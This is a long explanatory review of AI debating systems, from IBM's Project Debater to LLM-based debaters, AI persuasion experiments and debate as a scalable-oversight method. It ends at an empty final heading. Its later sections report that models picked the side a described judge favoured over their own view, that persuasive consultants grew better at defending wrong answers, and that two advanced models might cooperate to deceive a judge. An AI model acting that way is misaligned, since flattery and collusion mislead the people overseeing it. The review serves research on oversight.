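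Project Debater's best-known debate took place in San Francisco on 11 February 2019, against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world championships. The motion was that preschool should be subsidized. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the format. Both sides learned the motion 15 minutes beforehand. They took turns giving an opening speech of up to four minutes, a second speech of the same length and a two-minute closing statement. Project Debater spoke first, so it had to answer Natarajan's opening speech as soon as he finished it.

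The system argued that preschool helps break the cycle of poverty. Natarajan answered that subsidies would use up resources and that some families would still be priced out. According to CNN Business (2019), Natarajan used his second speech to answer particular points, for example by saying that no government has an unlimited budget. To the reporter, the system's second speech seemed instead to continue its opening, and its best counterarguments came only in the closing statement.

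The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won. Support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won. VentureBeat (2019) called the result a draw, saying that 17% had changed their minds in each direction. If the totals are correct, that must be wrong, because equal movement in both directions would have left them unchanged. Government Technology also credits Natarajan with the 17%, out of 416 people who voted both times.

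The vote is weak evidence about the quality of the replies. Slonim and colleagues point out that the system could win over at most 21% of the audience, because 79% already agreed with it, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. How much the audience learned is also weak evidence, because a speaker can inform people by reading out studies without answering the opponent. More than half of the audience said that Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject, and about 20% said so of Natarajan.

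### Preparing replies before the opponent speaks

Project Debater worked in seven steps:

1. Long before the debate, software splits about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexes them by their words and by the Wikipedia subjects they mention.
2. When the motion arrives, the system searches this index for claims and evidence.
3. It works out which side each sentence supports.
4. It compiles a list of claims that the opponent might make, called leads, and attaches possible replies.
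5. Speech recognition turns the opponent's speech into text, and a neural network divides the text into sentences and adds punctuation.
6. The system checks which of the leads the opponent actually stated.
7. It selects replies to some of them, fits these into a template and reads the result aloud.

The search in the second step looks for word patterns, such as a word like "research" followed by "that", then the topic, then a positive or negative word. For a motion to ban gambling, it finds a sentence about research warning that gambling is a public health issue. Another model then ranks the results. Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2021), in *Project Debater APIs*, report that 95% of its 40 top-ranked sentences were real evidence on the topic.

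Mistakes about which side a sentence supports are more dangerous, because the system may argue for its opponent. *Advances in Debating Technologies*, a tutorial by the IBM team (Slonim, 2021), gives the example of a motion in favour of the free market and a claim that government intervention is important for preventing monopolies. The claim supports government intervention, which contrasts with the free market, so it opposes the motion. Negation also makes it harder to identify the side. If a study found "no evidence" that violent games cause aggression, the system has to classify the part about aggression and then reverse the result. After discarding the tenth of cases with the lowest confidence, the live version classified about 95% of claims and 90% of evidence correctly.

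Some of the leads are newspaper claims that support the other side. Others come from a library of general arguments that people wrote by hand, or from iDebate, a website of arguments for and against particular motions, if it covers the topic. Each source supplies its own replies. For a newspaper claim, the system looks for evidence that mentions the same subjects and supports its own side. If the opponent uses a word such as "harmful", the system can also fall back on a stock response to that word.

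Suppose the motion is to increase the use of telemedicine, and the opponent says: "A doctor on a screen can't feel a swollen abdomen, and sooner or later a patient will pay for that." Slonim's tutorial contains an entry that could answer this. It has three parts:

- The query describes what the opponent might claim: degraded care.
- The quoted claim is how the system will refer to it: the care offered by telemedicine is not as good as traditional care.
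- The reply is that comparative studies have found no correlation between telemedicine and patients' prognosis.

The system first has to recognise that the sentence expresses the query. The two share no words, so a keyword search would miss the match, but a method that compares meanings might find it. If it does, the system tells the audience that its opponent thinks telemedicine offers worse care, and then cites the studies.

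This would sound like a direct answer, but the opponent's point was only about patients who need a physical examination, and studies of patients in general might not show any harm to that group. The quoted claim generalizes the opponent's point, and the reply answers the general version. The system can't write a new reply about examinations because it has to choose from the ones it has prepared.

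### A library of general replies

Debates on different subjects often involve the same principles. *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (Orbach, Bilu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the claim that a policy harms minorities. A speaker can use it against school vouchers or voter registration laws, or in support of criminal justice reform. In all three cases, an opponent can reply that society should judge the policy on its merits and address historical wrongs separately. Competitive debaters prepare general arguments like these because they can't research every topic in advance.

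Orbach and colleagues built a library by asking an experienced debater to write common claims and a reply to each, with blanks for the policy under debate. She wrote 39 pairs without seeing the test motions. The researchers edited them and added the opposites of some claims, which brought the total to 55. They tested these on 200 recorded speeches about 50 motions, with two speeches for and two against each.

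On average, annotators judged about 25 of the 55 claims relevant to each motion. More than half of the claims were relevant to at least 20 motions, but only 5% were relevant to all 50. "Animals have rights" was relevant to just three. Crowd workers then checked the speeches for the relevant claims and found that speakers had made 41% of them. Every speech contained at least one, and the average speech contained 6.7. Claims that iDebate listed for the specific topic were no more likely to appear than the general ones, and because there were fewer of them, the average speech contained only 1.8.

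The speakers stated only 7% of the relevant claims explicitly and made 34% implicitly. In a debate about ending cheerleading, for instance, one speaker said that the only clear moral system is one "in which we value individual preference". A listener who has followed the speech can infer that a ban would limit personal choice, but a program that compares single sentences with the list of claims is likely to miss this.

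Orbach and colleagues found that software detected the claims badly. A method that compared the meanings of sentences scored 0.64 on a measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found. A method that ignored the speech and predicted the claims most common in other debates scored 0.78. The language model BERT also did worse than this method, though it was trained only on examples of explicit mentions.

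Guessing the common claims works because a few of them come up in almost every debate. Among the most confident fifth of the guesses, 83% were correct, but the same five claims accounted for 77% of them. A system that relied on this method would give nearly the same rebuttal in every debate. It would often correctly identify a claim the opponent had made, but it would never answer a new argument.

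In a separate test, crowd workers read or heard a speech, confirmed that it contained the claim and then judged the reply. Most of them called the reply plausible in 87% of 103 cases. When they all agreed that a reply was inappropriate, it was usually because the reply didn't suit the topic. For example, one motion proposed goal-line technology, which shows whether a football has crossed the line. The opponent claimed that it would cause greater problems in the future. The stored reply was that governments have obligations to their citizens in the here and now, but governments have nothing to do with goal-line technology.

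A plausible reply can still be a poor one. If the opponent says that a policy is good for the economy, the library's reply is that the economy can't be the only consideration and that in this case the harms outweigh any economic benefits. The debater who wrote this didn't know what the case would be. The first claim is true of almost any policy, so it does little to help the judge assess this one. The second would decide the matter if it were true, but the entry includes no evidence for it. A more specific reply would give the judge something to check, but it would fit fewer debates, so someone would have to write many more replies.

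Project Debater used a more elaborate version of this library, which grouped arguments under about 50 themes, such as technology or the environment. A template that suited one topic could produce nonsense with another. Slonim's tutorial gives the sentence "People enjoy gambling, therefore we should attempt to fix it rather than eliminate it". The same template also produced "People enjoy assisted suicide".

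### How well the whole system performed

Slonim and colleagues tested the finished system, Project Debater, on 78 motions. The first test covered only opening speeches, which don't have to answer an opponent. Crowd workers read nine speeches on each motion without knowing who or what had written them. They rated Project Debater's speeches above those of all the other automatic systems, including one based on the language model GPT-2, and slightly below those of human experts.

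The second test came closer to a debate. Twenty crowd workers read an opening speech by the system, a speech by a human expert on the other side, and the system's second speech. They rated how strongly they agreed that the system had given "a decent performance". The average rating was at least 4 out of 5 for 50 of the motions and above the midpoint for all but three.

For comparison, some readers saw a second speech that the system had written for a different motion, and rated it lower. This shows that they noticed when a speech was about the wrong subject, but not that they noticed whether it answered the opponent. A better test would have used a second speech that the system had written on the same motion against a different opponent. If readers had rated that speech as highly as the one written for the actual debate, the replies would have been adding little.

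Replies made up only 11.3% of the words in all the system's speeches on the 78 motions, and references to the opponent's claims another 2.4%. Arguments from newspapers made up 41.8%, general arguments from the library 27% and stock phrases 17.6%. These totals include opening speeches, so the share of replies in the second speeches must have been higher. Still, the figures fit CNN Business's impression of a speech that mostly continued the system's own case.

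The researchers then examined the system's errors on another 36 motions. Nearly every debate contained small errors, such as an argument for the wrong side, an argument off the topic or a sentence that made no sense out of context. More serious errors affected whole speeches. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, the system talked about livestock. On whether to subsidise athletes, it stayed on the subject of athletes but gave several arguments about how sport damages their health, and only partly addressed whether subsidies were a good policy.

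The system also said much less in its weak debates. Its three speeches averaged 793 words in the lowest-rated group and 1,496 in the highest-rated group. This was partly by design, because each piece of text had to pass several strict confidence tests before the system would use it. The tests kept out many mistakes but also much relevant material. A debater like this would often leave a good argument unanswered because its confidence that the opponent had made the argument was too low.

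IBM later offered parts of the technology as 12 online services, but none of them finds a reply to an opponent's claim. Bar-Haim and colleagues describe how IBM used one of the services to summarise more than 550,000 sentences from a staff survey.

### Retrieving counterarguments without a prepared list

Slonim's tutorial describes a 2018 method by Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein that looks for a reply without predicting the opponent's claim. It searches a collection of arguments for one whose topic is as similar as possible to that of the opponent's argument and whose stance is as different as possible. In the telemedicine debate, it would look for an argument about physical examinations that takes the other side. This could give a closer match than a general reply, but only if the collection contains such an argument. Even then, an argument that takes the opposite side on the same topic may not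 answer the opponent's point.

A system must also decide which part of the speech to attack. In a 2020 experiment described in the tutorial, Jo and colleagues trained BERT to predict which sentences in an argument people had attacked. Its first choice was correct 49.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a random choice and 51.7% for people. When the task was to pick a sentence that someone had attacked successfully, BERT scored 28.3% and people 27.8%, so even people are poor at predicting which sentences can be attacked successfully.

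### What language models changed

In 2021, Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a single neural network could handle a whole debate. Language models have since made most of Project Debater's separate components unnecessary. A model can read the transcript of a speech, recognise an implicit claim from its context and write a reply to that claim. For example, it can respond directly to a telemedicine opponent's mention of swollen abdomens.

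A fluent reply can still rest on invented evidence or answer a minor point. Two recent systems try to improve on a model's unaided replies. R-Debater gives the model arguments from earlier debates, and TreeDebater helps it plan. Both have been compared with Agent4Debate, an earlier system in which several copies of a model share the work of searching, analysing, writing and reviewing.

#### R-Debater: finding material in earlier debates

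*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that debaters reuse and adapt old arguments. The system draws on 1,000 debates from formal Chinese tournaments. Before a debate, a language model labels each speech in the collection with the argument schemes it uses, such as argument from expert opinion, and rates how well the speech uses them.

When it is the system's turn to speak, it analyses everything the opponent has said so far. It turns the opponent's claims into short logical statements of the form "A causes B", links them into a chain of reasoning and looks for contradictions and unsupported assumptions. It also searches the collection for speeches that contain keywords from the debate and keeps those most similar to the current debate. It then writes a draft using the flaws it found and the best retrieved speeches. Another copy of the model checks whether the draft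 supports the right side, is relevant and uses the schemes properly. If the draft fails any of these checks, the system revises it and checks again.

Li and colleagues give an example from a debate about whether young workers should challenge workplace culture. The opponent said that questioning existing systems "will only cause internal disorder". R-Debater identified this as a false choice between order and questioning, and retrieved a case in which the technology company Meituan had benefited from an employee feedback scheme. It replied that constructive questioning helps organisations adapt, and that many successful companies had used employee feedback to improve culture and efficiency.

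The reply correctly targets the inference that questioning leads to disorder. But it omits Meituan and mentions only "many successful companies", so a judge has no named company to look up. Li and colleagues contrast the reply with a vaguer speech by a simpler retrieval system, but that system was arguing for the other side, so there was no reason for it to rebut this opponent.

In a broader comparison, each system was given the beginning of a debate and asked for the next speech, using 32 debates from outside the collection. An automatic measure, InspireScore, rated the speeches for persuasiveness, logic and use of facts. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, R-Debater scored 0.822 overall, Agent4Debate 0.783 and GPT-4o by itself 0.641. On use of facts, R-Debater scored 0.627 and Agent4Debate 0.631. R-Debater had a clear lead on facts only with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.701 against 0.618. GPT-4o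 without retrieval scored just 0.226 on facts, so retrieval of some kind clearly helped, but searching old debates was usually no better for facts than Agent4Debate's own search.

In full debates between the two systems, another automatic judge, Debatrix, preferred R-Debater. Twenty members of a university debating association also compared the single speeches without knowing which system had written each one. They chose R-Debater's speech 76% of the time, Agent4Debate's 16% and the plain model's 8%. These percentages could come from as few as 38 choices.

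Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system, this time with GPT-4o mini. Without the search for flaws in the opponent's case, the InspireScore fell from 0.831 to 0.761. Without the argument schemes, it fell to 0.528, largely because the speeches became much less persuasive. The search for flaws is the part most directly concerned with answering the opponent, so the first result is some evidence that it improves replies. But InspireScore measures the speech as a whole, and neither it nor the debaters' preferences measure how often R-Debater found a real flaw.

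#### TreeDebater: deciding which points to answer

*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeDebater, a system that has to choose what to answer because a speaker with four minutes can't answer everything.

Before the debate, TreeDebater builds "rehearsal trees". It starts with a claim it might make, adds counterarguments that the opponent might use, then answers to those, and so on. Scoring models estimate how strongly each argument attacks the one above it and, further down the tree, how much it helps the argument it defends. These estimates give each argument x an initial strength *f*<sub>0</sub>(x). To look k steps ahead, the system subtracts the strongest counterargument:

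*f*<sub>k</sub>(x) = *f*<sub>0</sub>(x) − γ · max *f*<sub>k−1</sub>(y)

Here y is any direct counterargument to x, and γ reduces the effect of later steps because a debater may drop that line of argument.

Suppose the claim that preschool subsidies reduce poverty has an initial strength of 0.8, and γ is 0.5. The opponent could object that the money would do more good elsewhere (0.6) or that some families would still be priced out (0.4). With one step of lookahead, the claim scores 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Now suppose the objection about money has a good answer (0.8) but the objection about prices has only a weak one (0.2). The first objection falls to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the second to 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. With two steps of lookahead, the claim scores 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the objection about prices is now the more serious one. These scores measure an argument's expected effect, so a false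 argument that works well can score highly.

During the debate, the system keeps a second kind of tree to record each side's claims and the attacks on them. It uses this tree to list its possible next moves, which are to make a new claim, reinforce an old one, attack an opponent's claim or answer an attack. It looks up prepared material for each move in the rehearsal trees. A language model then selects from these moves, drafts the speech and revises it in response to comments from a simulated audience.

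The speech then has to fit the time limit. TreeDebater starts with a target of 130 words a minute, or 520 words for a four-minute speech. But language models are bad at keeping to a word limit, and some words take longer to say than others. The system therefore converts the draft to audio, measures how long it lasts, and lengthens or shortens the draft until it fits.

In one test, Wang and colleagues had people follow a debate up to a certain point and then compare two versions of the next speech, one from TreeDebater and one from Agent4Debate. With the model DeepSeek-V3, judges preferred TreeDebater's version in 50% of comparisons and Agent4Debate's in 20%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 45% and 28%. For rebuttal speeches alone, TreeDebater won 12 comparisons and lost 5 with DeepSeek, but won 4 and lost 6 with Gemini.

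In the other test, three people voted before and after each full debate, as the audience had in San Francisco. With Gemini, 46% of the votes shifted towards TreeDebater and 13% towards Agent4Debate. With DeepSeek, the figures were 40% and 30%, and TreeDebater's rebuttal and closing speeches received slightly lower ratings than Agent4Debate's. The test covered only four motions for Gemini and seven for DeepSeek, each debated twice with the sides swapped. On four of the seven DeepSeek motions, the same side won both times, whichever system was defending it.

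Part of TreeDebater's lead may also come from keeping its speeches within the time limit. Agent4Debate kept exceeding the limit, and the researchers cut its speeches off at that point.

Wang and colleagues found that Agent4Debate spent most of its rebuttal on the opponent's latest speech, while TreeDebater also returned to its own earlier claims, as human experts do. Returning to earlier claims makes sense in a contest for an audience's votes, but it may suit an AI debate less well. One judge gave a rebuttal by TreeDebater a low score for "picking apart every detail of the other side's argument", which a judge who wants to know whether an answer is correct might have found useful. Both systems were also optimised to persuade, and whether current models' skill at persuading people favours the truth is a separate question.

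### What "real time" can mean

Researchers use "real time" to mean three limits on a debater: a time limit, a cap on the length of each turn, and having to speak before seeing what the opponent is saying.

Time pressure was greatest for Project Debater, which had to reply as soon as Natarajan stopped. Slonim told ZME Science that speech recognition transcribed Natarajan as he spoke and that cloud algorithms used the text to build the rebuttal. Preparing the leads in advance left less to do in those few minutes. R-Debater has to retrieve speeches, analyse the opponent's case and revise its draft, and Li and colleagues say that the delay and computing costs make it hard to use in real time. The delay may not matter in a written debate, where the judge can wait. But developers who run very large numbers of debates to train a model have to pay for every search and revision.

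The length of a turn limits a debater even when there is plenty of time to think. Designers of AI debates impose this limit on purpose, because a judge can read only so much, and TreeDebater's planner addresses it. Choosing a minor point is especially harmful in a debate that follows a single line of argument, because the debater may have no room left for the important one.

When both debaters speak at the same time, each can only guess what the other is saying, even with more computing power or a longer turn. Project Debater made such guesses in its opening speeches. In one example from Slonim's tutorial, while defending the Paris climate agreement, it predicts that its opponent will put immediate human interests first and asks for evidence that ruining the environment would benefit anyone in the long run. If the opponent never makes that argument, the system has wasted part of its turn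 and attributed to the opponent a view it may not hold.

The rehearsal trees give some idea of how much a system can prepare by guessing what will come up. Wang and colleagues found that TreeDebater had prepared material on a similar claim for more than half of the moves open to it during a debate. It had nothing prepared for the rest, and could respond only because it had already seen the opponent's speech.

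## How strong are AI debaters now, and does strength favour the truth?

Project Debater lost the audience vote in its best-known debate, in 2019. Current language models persuade people better than champion debaters do, at least in text conversations. But a strong debater can defend a wrong answer as skilfully as a right one, so its skill helps a judge only if it benefits the side arguing for the right answer more than the other side.

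### AI models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that argued for the stance, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

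The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament, and four were world champions. The debaters picked the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points more than the control chat, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2.

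Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they were only about 1 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance, and the models still led by 4.1 points.

The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the models write at roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally the models replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Designers of AI debates usually cap the length of each turn, so the original lead probably overstates how far a model would outperform a person in such a debate.

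In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In a follow-up survey, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

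The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. People may also be more persuasive in speech or face to face. The chat software put the human persuaders at a further disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A more important limit for AI debate is that each participant heard only one side. Participants could object, but no second persuader attacked the first one's arguments. The policy questions also had no agreed correct answer, so the experiments couldn't measure whether persuasion made people's views more accurate.

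### AI scores for debate speeches

Human audiences are expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to judge the speeches instead. For example, *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) reports that its system won 85% of 20 simulated debates against cases written by people. Gemini chose the winners and often praised the quality and density of the system's evidence.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely AI models' ratings of debate speeches match human ones. In the study, 23 models rated 631 opening speeches from the evaluation of Project Debater, using the same five-point scale as the 15 people who rated each speech. Some models agreed with individual human raters as well as the raters agreed with each other. Larger models generally did better, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did poorly.

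Even the models that ranked speeches well gave lower scores than people did. Qwen-72B, one of the better judges, gave the human experts' speeches about 4 out of 5, as people had, but it gave speeches by the old model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. An AI judge can therefore exaggerate the difference between two debaters even when it identifies the better one.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had five of the best AI judges rate new speeches by GPT-4.1. All five preferred them to the human experts' speeches, but no people rated the new speeches, so we don't know whether a human audience would agree. GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with a clear introduction and summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of people talking. AI judges tend to favour polished style, which may explain some of the preference. The test also covered only opening speeches, so it did not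 measure how well GPT-4.1 answers an opponent.

Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a study from a competition for debating systems, found that leading models often agreed strongly with one another when evaluating debates. This was partly because models from the same family have similar training data. Estimates of the judges' accuracy based on this agreement didn't reliably match their official competition scores. The mismatch was largest for "Quality", the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that people should say only what is true and supported by evidence.

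### When does strength help the judge?

A debater's win rate combines its skill at defending right answers with its skill at defending wrong ones. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* separates the two by giving each debater two Elo ratings, on the scale used for chess players. If a debater with rating *E*<sub>C</sub> defends the correct answer and one with rating *E*<sub>I</sub> defends the incorrect answer, the correct side's chance of winning is:

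1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>I</sub> − *E*<sub>C</sub>)/400</sup>)

Suppose a model has a rating of 1,000 when it is right and 900 when it is wrong. If two copies debate each other, the formula gives the right side a 64% chance of winning. The judge's accuracy is therefore also 64%, because the judge is correct whenever the right side wins. Now suppose the developers improve the model in one of three ways, each of which adds 400 points in total:

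| Version | Rating when right | Rating when wrong | Wins against the original | Judge's accuracy when two copies debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 900 | 50% | 64% |
| Both sides gain equally | 1,200 | 1,100 | 74% | 64% |
| The right side gains more | 1,300 | 1,000 | 70% | 85% |
| The wrong side gains more | 1,100 | 1,200 | 76% | 36% |

The fourth column averages the new version's results when it defends the right answer and when it defends the wrong one. When it gains equally on both sides, the new version beats the original about three times in four, but the judge is no more accurate than before. The version in the last row has the highest win rate, so a developer who chose a debater by win rate alone would pick it, even though it would be the worst one to use for oversight.

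This calculation assumes two opponents. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that also works for a single adviser. Let *p*<sub>T</sub> be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is:

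log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>

If a judge gives a model's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29, so a model that wants the judge's approval has some reason to tell the truth. If the model became so persuasive that the judge gave 0.95 in both cases, the difference would be zero, and the judge's approval would give the model no reason to prefer the truth.

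### Persuasion without an opponent

Studies of single AI persuaders give little reason to expect the right side to gain more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought the AI had lied or made things up.

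In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants took an online quiz while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade, whether the answer was right or wrong. It made participants more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

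In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the adviser that had been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had been wrong 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Arguing for the truth helped an adviser only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

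A judge in scalable oversight does not get this kind of feedback, because debate is meant for questions whose correct answers the judge cannot look up.

### Khan and colleagues' test with hidden passages

An opponent could change this by exposing false claims. Khan and colleagues tested the idea on difficult QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories, which only the debaters could read. The debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and software marked which quotations really came from the story. The judges' accuracy, with the strongest debaters and consultants, was:

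| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, without retraining the models. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which couldn't read the story and didn't know the correct answer, chose the version most likely to convince a judge. In another method, a model criticised the argument and the debater rewrote it, but debaters were less persuasive with this method than when the second model chose from several versions.

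Applying these methods to four language models produced 20 debaters, which competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and the difference was larger for the more persuasive ones. When copies of the same debater then faced each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters. This matches the third row of the worked example, where the right side gains more. The pattern also held with other AI judges, although weaker judges were less accurate.

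The same kind of optimisation had the opposite result in consultancy, where the model has no opponent. As consultants became more persuasive, they improved more at defending wrong answers than correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training on human feedback had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending incorrect ones.

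The human judges' mistakes suggest one reason why stronger debaters helped. Judges most often chose the wrong answer because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by quoting the wrong passage. A more skilful debater would find better evidence in the story, but there is less real evidence to find for a wrong answer. Judges also had some sense of when they might be wrong. In debates without questions from the judge, they gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

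### How far the result extends

Much of debate's advantage over giving the judge no help came from hiding the story, since a quotation alone could give the judge information it needed. Later studies in which the judge could see everything found less benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises these studies as showing that, without hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat direct answering and helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

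The consultants had read the story too, so hidden information alone can't explain why debate beat consultancy or why persuasiveness had opposite effects in the two. But the result may depend on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that made it right. Many real disputes have no equally simple tool for checking the evidence.

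Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where no text was hidden from the judge. They used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and gave some of the stronger models a calculator that the judge didn't have. More persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from arguing for the truth, but more persuasive consultants did not. Consultancy gave models less reason to be truthful than scoring them on whether they agreed with the judge's own answer. The experiment was small, and in both studies the researchers had to instruct models to defend wrong answers. If current models are bad at defending wrong answers because developers have trained them to be honest, both results could overstate the advantage of being right.

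*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) covers a wider range of debaters and judges. Its results suggest that a judge specialised in oversight might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters, provided the debaters really oppose each other. Two advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. The study also compared debate with three other oversight games. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, but success rates in all four games fell as that system became stronger.

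The most persuasive debaters in Khan and colleagues' tournament used GPT-4 Turbo, which is much older than most of the models that beat the champion debaters. The tournament shows that persuasiveness favoured the truth among debaters up to that level, on questions that a quotation could usually settle. We can only guess whether the trend continues with current models.

### Arguing for and against what a model believes

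In these tests, a debater with the wrong answer might have believed it, so it wasn't necessarily lying. Irving and colleagues' premise, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, could apply differently to a sincerely mistaken debater. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore measured models' beliefs before the debates, which covered moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

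Carro and colleagues asked four models each question five times, reworded it and discarded the questions on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145 of the original 300. The models then debated one another, sometimes defending their own answer and sometimes the opposite one, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own answer, and they were also more persuasive in consultancy.

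Before some of the debates, the researchers described a judge who disagreed with the model, then let the model choose its side. The models often chose the view they expected the judge to hold over their own, but rarely abandoned their own view when no judge was described. A debater that can choose its side may therefore give up the advantage of arguing for what it believes in order to please the judge. The judge in the debates themselves was told to be objective and didn't play the character described.

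The researchers also had GPT-5-chat compare individual arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view. GPT-5-chat usually rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also contained more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold may take more effort and lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. Rewarding arguments for their apparent quality could favour those against the model's own view.

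The judge's own opinions could explain the higher win rates for sincere arguments. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, an average of 84.5% of the judge's verdicts on a question gave the same answer, even though the debaters changed. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared many of the debaters' views, a model defending its own view would often also be defending the judge's, and would win more often even if its arguments were no better. When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models.

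Carro and colleagues think their results support Irving and colleagues' premise. But the questions had no agreed correct answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether sincere debaters lead a judge to the truth. If sincerity makes a model more persuasive, it does so even when the model's belief is wrong.

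## When does an opposing reply help the judge, and do further rounds add anything?

Testing whether debate leads a judge to the truth requires questions with known answers and a record of what the judge decides without an opposing reply. In a 2018 test with images of digits, debate made the judge more accurate, but two tests with human judges in 2022 found no benefit. Later studies found large benefits, small ones or none, depending mainly on what the judge could see and whether it could check the critic's claims.

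### From hidden stories to visible problems

In the 2022 tests by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, people judged debates about hard reading-comprehension questions, and debate didn't help them, whether it lasted one turn or two. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, also used human debaters but reported that debate did help. Easier questions can't explain the difference, because both groups took their questions from QuALITY, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points out.

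Elasky and colleagues point instead to the fact that Michael's judges couldn't read the story. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' errors in Michael's consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the story can quote what the consultant leaves out.

Michael's judges had no strong opinion before the debate, so the experiment couldn't show whether a good reply overcomes confirmation bias. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* accounted for judges' prior beliefs and found that those who started with less confidence gained more from debate. Michael and colleagues also warned that on some questions both sides' best arguments might be too complex for the judge, and the debate would end in stalemate.

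Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to AI judges and to tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images, where the judge usually sees the whole problem. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks and sometimes absent. They found some evidence that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, however, stronger debaters made no difference to the judge's performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. This is to be expected when both debaters improve together. The judge did better as its own general ability rose.

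### Elasky and colleagues' test on code and puzzles

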